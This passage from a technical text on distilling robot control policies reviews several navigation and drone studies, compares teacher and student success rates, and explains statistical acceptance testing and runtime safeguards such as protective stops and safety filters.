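In simulation, the student is only 2 points behind. It loses another 30 on the robot, and an engineer who had tested only the student there would probably blame the simulator for all 30. But the teacher lost only 10 points in the same move. If $T$ and $S$ are the success rates of teacher and student, the part of the student's fall that the teacher did not share is

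$$(S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{real}})-(T_{\text{sim}}-T_{\text{real}})=30-10=20$$

points. The student may have worse sensors than the teacher, or it may have copied the teacher's actions without learning to cope with changed conditions. A third policy, trained by reinforcement learning on the student's own sensors, helps to tell these apart, as in the robot-arm experiment described earlier.

Real runs take time, so such estimates are usually rough. With 30 real runs per policy, the 20-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 21 points, even if the simulated rates were exact. Halving the margin would take 120 runs per policy.

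Often the teacher has no results from a real robot, because its privileged inputs are not normally available outside the simulator. Engineers can sometimes measure these inputs, for example by tracking every obstacle in a test room with motion-capture cameras, but friction and contact forces are harder to obtain. They can also choose a teacher that needs only ordinary sensors. Roth and colleagues used such a teacher, so they could run both it and its decision trees on the same outdoor robot. Or engineers can replace the privileged input with data from an ordinary sensor, but then the teacher on the robot has less information than the one the student copied.

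### A laser-guided teacher and a camera-guided student

Finke and colleagues gave their warehouse teacher privileged information through an ordinary sensor, the flat laser scanner it steers by. During training, the simulated laser measured the distance to enlarged collision shapes instead of to the obstacles themselves, so the scan showed an opening only where the whole robot would fit. On the real robot, the student steers by depth estimated from four cameras that together cover its full surroundings.

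In simulation, Finke and colleagues tested the teacher with the enlarged shapes and with ordinary ones.

| Obstacles | Teacher, enlarged shapes | Teacher, ordinary shapes | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 89% | 96.5% |
| 15 | 93% | 73.5% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 58% | 92% |
| 25 | 89.5% | 50% | 82% |

The student learned from the teacher with the enlarged shapes, so comparing the two shows the effect of distillation. The student ranged from 1.5 points better than that teacher to 7.5 points worse. Finke and colleagues do not state how many runs each rate is based on, but all the rates are multiples of half a point, which would fit 200 runs. If each rate does come from 200 runs, only the 7.5-point gap, measured with 25 obstacles, is larger than chance would usually produce.

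Missing information could explain that difference. The student has to judge from its depth images whether the robot fits between two obstacles, while the teacher's scan showed narrow gaps as closed. More obstacles create more of these gaps. Low image resolution is a less likely cause, because the student's network reduces the images to about one column per degree, slightly finer than the teacher's scan, which is reduced to a resolution of 1.2 degrees.

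When obstacles have ordinary shapes, the teacher misses those above or below the plane of its laser, and its success rate falls to 50 per cent in the most crowded setting. The student outperforms this version because its cameras see the full height of an obstacle, so its lead does not mean that it drives better than the policy it copied.

The real-world tests took place in an 8 m by 8 m arena with objects of various sizes. Each policy drove from the same starting point to three goals, ten times each.

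| Goal | Teacher, ordinary laser | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All | 11 of 30 (37%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

This difference is too large to be due to chance. Most of the teacher's failures were collisions with low obstacles that its laser could not detect. The teacher hit a ladder in two of the three runs to goal A that Finke and colleagues plotted. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that cameras work better than a flat laser scanner among such obstacles, but little evidence about distillation.

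The teacher would need the enlarged shapes on the real robot too. Since the obstacles stood still, Finke and colleagues could have measured their positions and computed the scan that the enlarged shapes would produce. If this teacher had succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, the student would have been 17 percentage points behind it on the robot, compared with an average of 3 in simulation.

The student's own reality gap is also uncertain. Its four simulated success rates ranged from 82 to 96.5 per cent, and it succeeded in 80 per cent of its 30 real runs. With so few runs, the true rate in the arena could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 per cent, so the data fit both no loss and a loss of more than 30 points. Finke and colleagues report no simulated runs in a copy of the arena, so it is unclear which of the four simulated rates is the right comparison. The real runs cover only three routes. The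 student failed four times on the way to B and never on the way to C, so a different set of goals could have given a different average. Finke and colleagues do not state whether its six failures were collisions or timeouts.

A motion-capture system gave both policies the exact distance and direction of the goal, so that they would differ only in how they sensed obstacles. This made the task easier than warehouse work. A robot without motion capture has to estimate its own position, and if that estimate is off by 60 cm, the robot will stop 60 cm from the goal even if it avoids every obstacle.

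### Why the student oscillated

The student reached its goals but repeatedly corrected its course from side to side. Finke and colleagues attribute these oscillations to a combination of inference latency, errors in estimated depth and inaccuracies in the simulator's model of the robot's motion. They did not test the three causes separately, but their other results are relevant to each.

Latency could plausibly make the robot overshoot. On its Jetson Orin AGX, the depth network takes 50 ms (with a standard deviation of 8 ms), and holding each command brings the average delay to about 100 ms. Exposing the images, running the policy and moving the motors add more delay, but there are no figures for these steps. By the delay calculation in the previous section, a 100 ms delay would cause overshoot if the student's steering gain were above about 3.7 per second. On the Orin NX, which is about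 half as fast, a gain above about 2.5 per second would be enough.

The depth errors were substantial even after Finke and colleagues had used 24,499 pairs of colour and depth images to adapt the network to warehouses. The adaptation more than doubled the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, a standard measure of accuracy. By that measure, an obstacle 2 m away can appear anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5 m away and still count as correct. The estimates were more accurate at close range. If the error also changes from one image to the next, an obstacle seems to move back and forth, and the student may steer back and forth in response. Training prepared the student for some of this, because the simulator added seven kinds of distortion to its depth images, including random changes of scale, and cut off everything beyond 5 m.

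An inaccurate motion model is unlikely to fully explain the oscillation, because Finke and colleagues report it only for the student, and the teacher drove the same robot. They had also fitted the simulated wheels to recordings of the real robot's motion, including the range of speeds too low for its motors to turn.

Imitation itself is another possible cause, which they do not list. The teacher's reward penalised abrupt changes from one command to the next, but the student's loss separately compares each command with the teacher's. A student that always turns 0.1 too far left has the same squared error as one that alternates between 0.1 too far left and 0.1 too far right, but only the second makes the robot oscillate.

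Three tests would help separate these causes. If the student oscillates in the simulator with accurate depth and no delay, imitation is the cause. If it oscillates only when the simulator adds 100 ms of delay, latency is enough to explain the problem. On the real robot, engineers could delay the teacher's commands by 50 ms, the time the depth network takes, and see whether the teacher starts to oscillate too.

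### A wheeled-legged robot in Zurich

Lee and colleagues tested a distilled policy over a much longer distance, but it handled only part of the task. Their robot has four legs, each ending in a motorised wheel. One network chooses the robot's speed and direction, and another moves the legs and wheels to achieve them. Lee and colleagues trained the two networks in three stages.

1. A teacher learned by reinforcement learning to follow random speed commands on rough ground. Its inputs included exact velocities, contact forces and the slope of the ground under each foot.
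2. A student with a memory learned to imitate the teacher from noisy motion sensors, joint readings and measurements of the terrain's height.
3. With the student's weights fixed, a navigation policy learned by reinforcement learning to send it speed commands. It issues them 10 times a second, and the student moves the joints 50 times a second.

The navigation policy is therefore not a student, so a wrong turn is not evidence about distillation. It still depends on the distilled policy, because one of its inputs is the student's memory, which includes information about the terrain.

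In the Glattpark district of Zurich, the robot covered 8.3 km on its way to 13 goals, averaging 1.68 m/s. It passed pedestrians, poles, stairs, grass and gravel. Before the mission, Lee and colleagues spent about 90 minutes scanning a 245 by 345 m area with a handheld laser, then drew a network of permitted paths by hand. They had to intervene in three kinds of situation.

- Children were in the robot's way. The operators stopped it as a precaution, although they expected it to avoid the children as it had avoided adults.
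- Tall grass had grown over a path since the scan. The robot stopped safely in front of it, and the operators started a new route calculation.
- In places such as long corridors, the robot lost track of its position and received unusable waypoints. It could still avoid obstacles but could not reach its goal until it had located itself again.

Lee and colleagues do not state how often each happened, so the rate of interventions per kilometre can't be calculated. Problems with the map and the localisation software caused the last two. Nothing in the account suggests that the distilled leg controller caused any of the interventions, which is good evidence that a student can work outdoors for kilometres. It is weaker evidence that the student lost nothing in distillation, because the teacher needed contact forces and noise-free measurements and so could not run on the robot for comparison.

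To avoid pedestrians, the robot also relied on a camera-based detector outside both networks. Software raised the terrain map within 50 cm of each detected person so that the navigation policy would treat the area as an obstacle. If the detector had missed someone, the policy would have had only the laser-based map, which does not capture moving obstacles well.

A student's errors also depend on the commands it receives. In a simulated copy of a real site, Lee and colleagues ran the distilled leg controller ten times with their navigation policy and ten times with a conventional planner. The robot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed by 0.24 m/s on average with the navigation policy and by 0.45 m/s with the planner. The planner sometimes commanded sudden changes of speed that the leg controller could not follow, and the robot overshot and collided. The navigation policy had trained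 with this particular student and had no collisions. It sometimes got stuck after exploring a wide area, because it stores only the last 20 positions, recorded half a metre apart. A developer who replaces the leg controller with a new student should therefore test the navigation policy again, even if the new student is more accurate.

These results date from 2024. *GuideWalk*, the 2026 humanoid system mentioned earlier, distils the navigation policy as well.

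### A two-tonne off-road vehicle

In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a student policy to control the steering and speed of a far heavier vehicle. They say it was the first full-scale off-road vehicle to drive with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher could not have driven the vehicle because its planning was too slow. A planning program calculated the teacher's route, with a waypoint every 6 m, by simulating many possible paths, which took about two seconds per step. At the teacher's average speed of 5.7 m/s, the vehicle would have travelled 11.5 m during each calculation, so the simulator paused until the result was ready.

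The student receives a waypoint only every 80 m and has to find its own way around ditches and obstacles in between. It chooses its next command in 2 ms. The teacher's privileged information is a dense route and a more detailed map of the surroundings, which the vehicle could produce, but too late for the student to use.

Wu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In half of the updates on average, the student learns by ordinary PPO from its own driving. In the others, it learns from recordings of the teacher by increasing

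$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \min(\rho,\,1.5)\,\Delta\right)\right].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the teacher's return from a state minus the return that the student's critic predicts for the student from that state. The ratio $\rho$ is the student's probability of choosing the teacher's action divided by the teacher's probability of choosing it. If the teacher obtained 12 points where the critic predicts 8, $\Delta$ is 4, and training makes the teacher's action more likely until $\rho$ reaches 1.5. If the teacher obtained only 5, the expression is zero and the student does not learn from the example. The student copies the teacher only where the teacher's return is higher than the critic's prediction, whereas behaviour cloning copies everything in the recording.

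Wu and colleagues compared several policies in simulation on 8 routes with steep slopes, 8 with obstacles and 15 with both.

| Policy | Slopes | Obstacles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with planner, simulator paused | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Student trained with TADPO | 75% | 85% | 67% |
| Student trained with DAgger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO without a teacher | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The student did worse than its teacher in all three groups. The difference is a single route on slopes but about four out of 15 on the mixed routes, so distillation probably reduced performance there. Some percentages do not correspond to a whole number of routes (85 per cent of 8 is 6.8), which suggests that some results combine several runs.

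The DAgger student reached none of its goals, although it covered between 58 and 83 per cent of the distance. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that added up until the vehicle reached states unlike those in training, but DAgger was designed to prevent this. Contradictory labels may be a better explanation, because the teacher's dense route can depend on ditches that the student cannot yet see.

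Wu and colleagues trained a different policy for the real vehicle, a Sabercat. They removed the student's view from above, which would have been demanding to reconstruct from the vehicle's cameras, and replaced its image network with a fixed one trained on ordinary pictures. Waypoints were 20 m apart for the student and 4 m apart for the teacher. The simulated vehicle was an ordinary car, but the Sabercat turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the new policy commands a forward speed and a turning rate instead of throttle and steering. Wu and colleagues do not give simulated success rates for this policy, so its results on the real vehicle cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

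The Sabercat completed an 800 m course near Pittsburgh, with steep ground and tight turns, at an average of 3.4 m/s. It stayed within 0.45 m of the intended path on average. Wu and colleagues also tested it on a 120 m section with groups of traffic barrels, which they rearranged at random for each of 12 runs. It completed an average of 71 per cent of that distance.

The 71 per cent is the average share of the distance covered, not a success rate. At most eight of the 12 runs can have reached the end, because nine complete runs would have put the average at 75 per cent or more. Eight complete runs would have given 83 per cent if the other four had stopped halfway. It is also possible that no run reached the end, since the average would be the same if every run had stopped at 71 per cent of the distance. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a high percentage of obstacle avoidance and do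 not state whether the incomplete runs ended in a collision, a halt or an intervention by the operators.

The cause is just as unclear. The student may have failed to learn how the teacher avoids obstacles, the fixed image network may have made errors on real barrels, or the simulated car may have handled too differently from the real vehicle, which turns by skidding. Running the deployed policy in the simulated forest where it trained would help identify the cause. If it completed about 71 per cent of the distance there too, the student was inadequate before it was deployed. If it completed nearly all of the distance, the gap between simulation and reality would be the most likely cause.

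Raymond Song (2026) continues this work in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning*. (A different Song compared distillation with direct training.) The thesis demonstrates further improvements to the deployed policy in simulation and describes a policy that drives between simulated trees.

### One flight controller from a thousand teachers

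In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) distilled a thousand teachers into one student that flies quadrotors, drones with four propellers. The student sets the speeds of the four motors based on the drone's position relative to a target, its orientation, its velocities and the last motor commands. It does not choose a route or receive information about obstacles, so a navigation policy or a person has to supply safe target positions.

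Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different weights, sizes, motors and thrust, and trained a separate teacher for each by reinforcement learning. Each teacher flew only one drone, so its network was already fitted to that drone and did not need to measure the drone's weight. The student does not receive the drone's properties and has to infer them from how the drone responds, which it can do because it has a memory of 16 numbers. In new simulated flights, a linear formula applied to these numbers predicted the ratio of thrust to weight, explaining 95 per cent of the variation.

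The student has 2,084 parameters, about 1/55 as many as each teacher. It uses less than a tenth of the available computing power even on the least powerful test drone. Training all the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and distillation took another 1.9 hours.

This one student policy flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without being adjusted for each drone. On a figure-eight course that takes 5.5 seconds per loop, its average error (root mean square) was between 0.17 and 0.29 m, depending on the drone. It also recovered after someone hit a drone from below hard enough to tip it by more than 90 degrees, and it flew a drone with mixed two- and three-blade propellers, which no simulated quadrotor had. Outdoors, it flew at up to 10 m/s in gusty wind.

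The teachers' drones exist only in the simulator, so a four-way comparison is impossible here. Eschmann and colleagues instead compared the student with an earlier policy trained for one real drone, the Crazyflie. On the 5.5-second figure eight, the earlier policy had a tracking error of 0.17 m and the student 0.19 m. Excluding height, the errors were 0.15 m and 0.19 m. Learning to fly many drones thus seems to have made the student a few centimetres less accurate on this one. However, the earlier policy was trained by a different procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation. Eschmann and colleagues mainly report tracking errors and filmed demonstrations, not how often flights ended in a crash.

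#### A delay that made drones bob up and down

On some of the smaller drones, the student made slow vertical oscillations. These drones received their velocity directly from a motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues suspected that it arrived late. When they delayed the velocity by 10 to 30 ms in the simulator, several kinds of drones oscillated in the same way. This shows that the suspected delay is enough to produce the fault, which is much stronger evidence than a list of possible causes.

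The delay is part of the reality gap, but distillation may have made the student more sensitive to it. According to Eschmann and colleagues, the student relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate how strongly a drone responds to its motors. If the velocity data arrives late, the drone seems not to have responded yet, and the student may add thrust it does not need. The teachers don't need to make this estimate because they have the information from the start. Adding the same delay to the teachers in simulation would show whether they oscillate less than the student. If they did, the student's need to estimate the motor response would be part of the cause.

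Eschmann and colleagues propose adding more noise to the velocity during training and giving the student accelerometer readings. The fault matters for a drone that has to fly under a beam or over a shelf, because the drone will not stay at the height its navigation policy has chosen, even if that height is safe.

### Four robot-specific teachers for navigation

*COMPASS* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to navigation. Developers normally adapt a navigation policy to each type of robot, but Liu and colleagues wanted one policy for a wheeled robot (Carter), a four-legged robot (Spot) and two humanoids (H1 and G1). Their method had three steps.

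1. They began with a policy that had learned to drive the wheeled robot from camera images by imitating conventional navigation software.
2. For each robot, reinforcement learning trained a second network to correct the first one's commands. If the original policy commands 0.5 m/s and the correction is −0.2, the robot moves at 0.3 m/s. The combined policy became that robot's teacher.
3. They recorded 320 runs of each teacher and trained one student to reproduce the teachers' commands. The student has an additional input that identifies the robot it is controlling.

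The table gives average success rates over four simulated environments (two warehouses, an office and a combined scene), each with 640 trials.

| Robot | Original policy | Robot-specific teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 45.3% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| H1 | 18.6% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| Spot | 7.0% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| G1 | 4.6% | 89.1% | 89.4% |

The student and teacher differed by at most 1.6 points in each of the 16 combinations of robot and environment, which is small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues warn that distillation can average the behaviour of different robots, but these results show no sign of it.

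The student had an easier task than most others in this section because it receives all the information its teachers received and its network has a similar structure. The input that identifies the robot prevents contradictory labels. In one test, G1 passes under a shelf that the taller H1 has to walk around. Without the robot's identity, the student might learn the average of their commands, as in the earlier pallet example.

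Liu and colleagues also tested removing the teachers' failed runs from the training data, which made little difference. The largest apparent gain, 4 points for H1 in the combined scene, is probably a copying error, because the success rate and travel time are both identical to those given for H1 in one of the warehouses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the failed runs contain unusual situations the student can learn from. This fits the concern that filtering for success also removes examples of recovery, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

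The February 2025 version of the paper reports no trials on physical robots, but Liu and colleagues ran the student on a Jetson AGX Orin. It took 29 ms per decision and used 422 MB of graphics memory, so it is fast enough for a real robot. They note that the original policy had transferred from simulation to real hardware, but that policy lacked the corrections that reinforcement learning added later. The simulator moved Carter's body directly according to each speed command, without modeling the wheels. Bono and colleagues trained a policy with instant changes of speed, and it failed almost completely once the simulated robot had realistic inertia. Carter's teacher and student could both fail on a real robot for the same reason, and their close agreement in simulation would not reveal the problem.

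## Deciding whether a distilled policy is safe to deploy

A distilled policy that is acceptable on a 30 kg robot among shelves may be unacceptable on a two-tonne vehicle among pedestrians. Developers therefore have to identify the harm a robot could do at a particular site, then collect evidence of how often that harm would occur.

### From lost behaviour to hazard

The faults described so far lead to different hazards.

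| Fault | One way simplification can cause it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Braking late | A decision tree replaces the braking curve with steps | The robot hits a person it had detected in time |
| Failing to yield | Rounding shifts the point at which the network switches from driving to waiting | The robot enters a crossing while someone is on it |
| Failing to resume | The same point shifts the other way | The robot blocks a lane, and people walk around it into traffic |
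| Freezing in a doorway | The student averages "forward" and "reverse" to zero | The robot blocks an exit |
| Oscillating beside people | The student's errors alternate between left and right | The robot swings into the gap it should have kept |

How badly a robot hurts someone in a collision depends partly on its kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$. A 30 kg robot at 0.5 m/s has about 4 joules, a 300 kg robot at 1 m/s has 150, and a two-tonne vehicle at 3.4 m/s has about 11,600. Doubling the speed quadruples both the energy and the braking distance, so a small delay in braking matters much more on a fast robot.

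The harm a robot can do also depends on its surroundings. A light robot can knock someone down a staircase, and a heavy one can crush a foot against a wall at very low speed. Oscillation that is harmless in an open hall can hurt someone in a corridor. If a robot 1 m long turns about its middle and weaves 15 degrees to either side, its front end moves about 13 cm each way, which is enough to hit a person standing 10 cm from its intended path.

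Standing still is safe only in some places, though engineers often treat it as the safe response to any problem. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², so a driver who first sees a frozen robot on an unlit road from 20 m away cannot stop in time. A robot that freezes in a fire exit may do no harm for months and then trap people during an evacuation. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air. For each part of the route, developers need to decide where the robot may stop and how it will get there if something goes wrong.

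None of the research discussed here traces a public robot accident to distillation. To find out whether distillation caused a collision, investigators would have to run the logged observations through the deployed student, the student before quantisation and, if they can reconstruct the privileged information, the teacher. If only the quantised student keeps driving, quantisation is a likely cause. If all three do, the fault probably lies in the teacher or the sensor data. Social Europe's commentary *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical accident in which a forklift's automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague and there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Without that record, investigators could not establish whether distillation was the cause.

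### What collision-free runs can prove

Suppose a robot completes 30 test runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest rate compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent. For $n$ runs,

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Collision-free runs | Highest compatible collision rate |
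|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a policy completes every test run without a collision, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate. Thirty clean runs, more than in many of the hardware trials described earlier, are therefore compatible with a collision rate of almost one in ten.

The test is also hard to pass. A robot with a true collision rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a collision. Developers can allow for one collision by planning a longer test in advance, but they then need 473 runs to show a rate below 1 per cent. They can't repair the policy after a collision and still count the earlier runs, because those runs tested a different policy.

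The runs must also be independent. Ten repetitions in each of 30 layouts make 300 runs, but if the outcome depends almost entirely on the layout, they provide little more evidence than one run per layout. In a simulator without randomness, repetitions of the same run add no evidence. Varying the layout, lighting, floor and people's movements makes each run more informative.

A collision rate of 1 per cent may still be far too high. At that rate, 20 robots each making 100 trips a day would have about 20 collisions a day. To show that the robots collide less than once in 100,000 trips, developers need about 300,000 collision-free runs. At 20 seconds per run, one robot would need 69 days of continuous driving. A simulator running 1,024 robots in parallel could finish the runs in under two hours even at real speed, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

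The numbers are worse for cars. Irfan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, who estimated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability and concluded that driving that distance on real roads was impractical.

### What targeted scenarios add

Developers can reduce the number of runs by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf in one of every 1,000 trips. This would probably not happen in 300 ordinary runs, but developers could stage it in all 300.

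A result from staged runs is a rate per dangerous situation, not per trip. To estimate the rate at the site, developers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

$$p_{\text{site}}=\sum_j P(j)\,p_j,$$

where $P(j)$ is the share of trips in which scenario $j$ occurs and $p_j$ is the collision rate in that scenario. (The formula assumes that each trip belongs to exactly one scenario, and uneventful driving is one of them.) If the robot has no collision in 300 staged runs, $p_j$ is below about 1 per cent. People stepping out then cause less than one collision in 100,000 trips, a result that would have taken about 300,000 ordinary runs.

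This saving depends on knowing $P(j)$. If people actually step out in one trip in 100, the limit is ten times higher. The staged runs must also resemble the real events. If testers always step out 2 m ahead of the robot but warehouse workers sometimes step out at 50 cm, the measured $p_j$ is too low. The formula also leaves out any hazard nobody thought to stage.

A collision rate measured at one site also may not hold at another. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that steer using a 2D laser scanner in three simulated environments. A policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations from the first environment behaved very differently in the other two.

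| Environment | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (source of the training data) | 93.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Second | 84.7% | 3.3% | 12.0% |
| Third | 68.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |

The same policy collides nine times as often in the third environment as in the second, and its main kind of failure changes from running out of time to hitting something. The overall collision rate of 13.1 per cent weights the environments equally, so it does not describe any actual site. A company with nine sites like the second for every one like the third should expect a collision rate of about 6 per cent.

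### An acceptance procedure

The acceptance rule that Irfan and colleagues used in Duckietown suits other distilled policies too. For measures on which a higher value is worse, such as collisions, a student passes a scenario only if, for every measure $k$,

$$q_k(\text{student})\le\tau_k\quad\text{and}\quad q_k(\text{student})-q_k(\text{original})\le\delta_k.$$

Here $q_k$ is the measured value, $\tau_k$ is an absolute limit, and $\delta_k$ is the largest deterioration allowed relative to the original policy on the same random seeds. The measures include collisions, near misses, crossing the stop line, restarting after a stop and minimum distance from pedestrians. A student must pass every measure. Suppose the limit is 5 near misses per 100 runs and the allowed deterioration is 1. A student with 4 near misses is within the limit, but it fails if the original policy had only 2, because that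 is an increase of 2.

Irfan and colleagues write that the second condition keeps the original policy's known weaknesses from counting against compression. Under the current rule, this works only if the original policy passes the absolute limits. A limit based on what is safe at the site may be too strict for it to pass, and then both the original and the distilled policy should fail.

A full procedure could go as follows.

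1. Choose the scenarios, the limits and the number of runs before seeing any results. Include situations in which the robot has to stop and start again, since both 8-bit students distilled on all five tasks failed there while still following lanes.
2. Record a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the exact file that will go on the robot, together with the versions of the software that runs it. Do all the following tests with this file on the target computer.
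3. Replay logged observations through the file and compare its commands with those of the reference network.
4. Run closed-loop tests after every simplification, with the target computer connected to the simulator and running in real time.
5. Compare the results with the original teacher's in each scenario.
6. Test on the real robot, starting at low speed, and log both the policy's own commands and those that reach the wheels.
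7. If the weights, precision, software, sensors or computer change, start again from step 2.

#### Why the exact file matters

Some software silently converts 16-bit numbers back to 32 bits, so a file labeled 16-bit may not run that way. Irfan and colleagues therefore had to check that their 16-bit network really computed with 16-bit numbers. Otherwise, they could have approved it after testing it only at 32 bits.

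Rounding a policy's numbers to fewer bits does not always make it faster or its file smaller. On their desktop-type processor, the 16-bit version took 26 per cent longer per decision than the 32-bit one, while the 8-bit version took 12.9 microseconds instead of 19.4. The 8-bit file was larger than the 32-bit one because the network was so small that the information about how to run it took up more space than the rounding saved. All of these results may differ on a robot's processor.

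Replaying logged inputs finds other mistakes, such as swapped inputs, wrong units or a missing normalisation step, but it cannot replace the closed-loop tests. As with the nano-drone's checks, correlation alone is not enough, so the comparison should include the size of the commands and the time each takes to arrive. If the student has a memory, both versions need the same starting memory and the whole sequence of observations.

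#### Why every stage needs a test

In the Duckietown experiment, testing only the final version would have found the fault at the stop line, but not the step that caused it. Irfan and colleagues therefore recommend producing evidence at every stage. They also recommend treating the states used for retraining as a safety-relevant part of the product, because the choice of these states determined which behaviours returned.

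Each version should be compared with the original teacher as well as with the version before it. If each of four simplifications is allowed to raise the collision rate by half a percentage point, the last student's collision rate may be 2 percentage points higher than the teacher's even though every step passed.

Testing the teacher and student on the same scenarios and seeds makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose that in 300 pairs of runs, both policies collide in 3 pairs, only the student in 6, and only the teacher in 1. The student's collision rate is 3 per cent and the teacher's is 1.3 per cent. If the two were equally safe, the student would be the one that collided in at least six of the seven pairs with a single collision about 6 per cent of the time, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the student is less safe. But if five of the student's six extra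 collisions involve a person coming from the right, developers have a specific fault to investigate by running more tests of that situation.

A protective stop on the real robot may prevent collisions that the policy would have caused. If the stop intervenes in 12 of 300 collision-free runs, the result is evidence that the policy and stop are safe together, but not that the policy is safe alone. Evaluators can use the log of the policy's own commands to see how much the system depends on the stop.

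### Finding failures that nobody staged

After deployment, developers can use logs to find scenarios their tests lacked. A large fleet produces too many logs to read by hand, so Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tried to group failures automatically.

1. From the images around each failure, a program keeps those that differ noticeably from the last one it kept.
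2. A model that can interpret images and text describes what happened and suggests a cause.
3. A language model sorts the explanations into groups several times, with differently worded instructions, and then merges the results into one list.
4. It assigns each failure to the groups that fit and flags those that fit none.

Gupta and colleagues applied the method to robot arms, car crashes filmed by dashboard cameras and indoor navigation. The robot-arm data included experts' explanations of the failures, so they could check the method's explanations against them. Using a language model to compare the two, they found agreement for 76 per cent of 100 simulated failures but only 57 per cent of 30 real ones. The groups can therefore help a developer decide what to look at, but the number of failures in each may be wrong.

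The method is given only failed runs, so a group's size is its share of the recorded failures, not a failure rate. Freezing may be especially hard to recognise because images from a robot that has stood still for a minute are nearly identical, and the first step may reduce them to a single image. Adding the robot's speed, its commands and the length of the stop would restore the missing information.

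When a robot fails to notice a low pallet, developers can find out whether distillation was responsible by rebuilding the scene in the simulator and running the teacher and each version of the student in it. If the teacher avoids the pallet and the student hits it, distillation or the student's sensors contributed. Developers can then add the scene to the acceptance test.

Failures can also help with retraining, as long as the student does not copy the actions that led to them. Wang and colleagues use recorded collisions only to train a critic, which learns which actions near obstacles lead to low reward. The policy still learns from successful runs alone, with more weight on the actions that the critic rates highly. They report that this lowered collision rates without reducing success. Simply mixing collisions into the training data of an existing method did not help. Its overall collision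 rate was 14.8 per cent with the mixture and 12.3 per cent with successes alone, though the difference is within the variation they report.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation on robot arms, Agia (2026) traces failures to the training demonstrations that most influenced them. A similar analysis of a distilled policy might show that it freezes in doorways because its training data includes a few hundred recordings of the teacher waiting for a door to open.

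### Safeguards while the robot is running

No test covers everything, so a robot also needs safeguards that work when its policy is wrong. These help most when they do not fail for the same reasons as the policy. Suppose the policy misses one obstacle in 100, and so does a separate automatic stop. If the misses are independent, both will miss one obstacle in 10,000, but if both miss the same forklift tines, the stop gives no protection against them.

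#### A separate protective stop

Many industrial robots have a safety laser scanner that triggers the brakes when anything enters a zone around the robot, whatever the policy commands. The scanner is easier to verify than a neural network because it is simpler, but one that scans only a single plane misses anything above or below that plane.

The laser on Finke and colleagues' teacher scanned a single plane and missed low obstacles. A protective stop that scanned the same plane would have missed them too. If a flat scanner is the only other safeguard, a camera-guided student is the robot's only protection against them. The developer then needs evidence from tests of the student alone in front of low and overhanging obstacles. Alternatively, the developer can add a second safety sensor that covers the heights the scanner misses.

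The zone also has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a collision. With a delay of 100 ms, the warehouse robot needs 17.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, as calculated earlier, and this takes 0.6 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 90 cm. A 20 cm zone is enough for a shelf, but the robot will still be moving when the person reaches it. A zone of more than a metre protects the person but may stop the robot in every narrow aisle.

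A stop can lead to another failure when the robot starts moving again. The student's inputs may include its previous command to drive at 0.5 m/s and a measured speed of zero, a combination that may never have appeared in training. Tests should therefore include unexpected stops and check that the robot resumes driving safely.

#### A safety filter

A safety filter changes the policy's command only when it would break a rule. For example, it can limit the speed so that the robot can always stop before the nearest obstacle. With an obstacle at distance $x$, a delay $d$ and a deceleration $a$, the highest safe speed is

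$$v=\sqrt{a^2d^2+2ax}-ad.$$

If the obstacle is 10 cm away, and $d$ is 0.1 seconds and $a$ is 1 m/s², the limit is 0.36 m/s. A student that commands 0.5 m/s slows to 0.36 m/s, and one that commands 0.2 m/s keeps its speed.

The filter depends on accurate estimates. On the wet floor from the earlier example, where the robot brakes at only 0.7 m/s², the robot would still hit the obstacle at about 0.2 m/s. The filter also cannot react to an obstacle that its sensors miss. Sometimes no command satisfies every rule, for instance when people approach from both ends of an aisle. If the student policy keeps steering the robot toward a gap narrower than the filter allows, the filter reduces every command to zero and the robot freezes.

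#### Detecting unfamiliar situations

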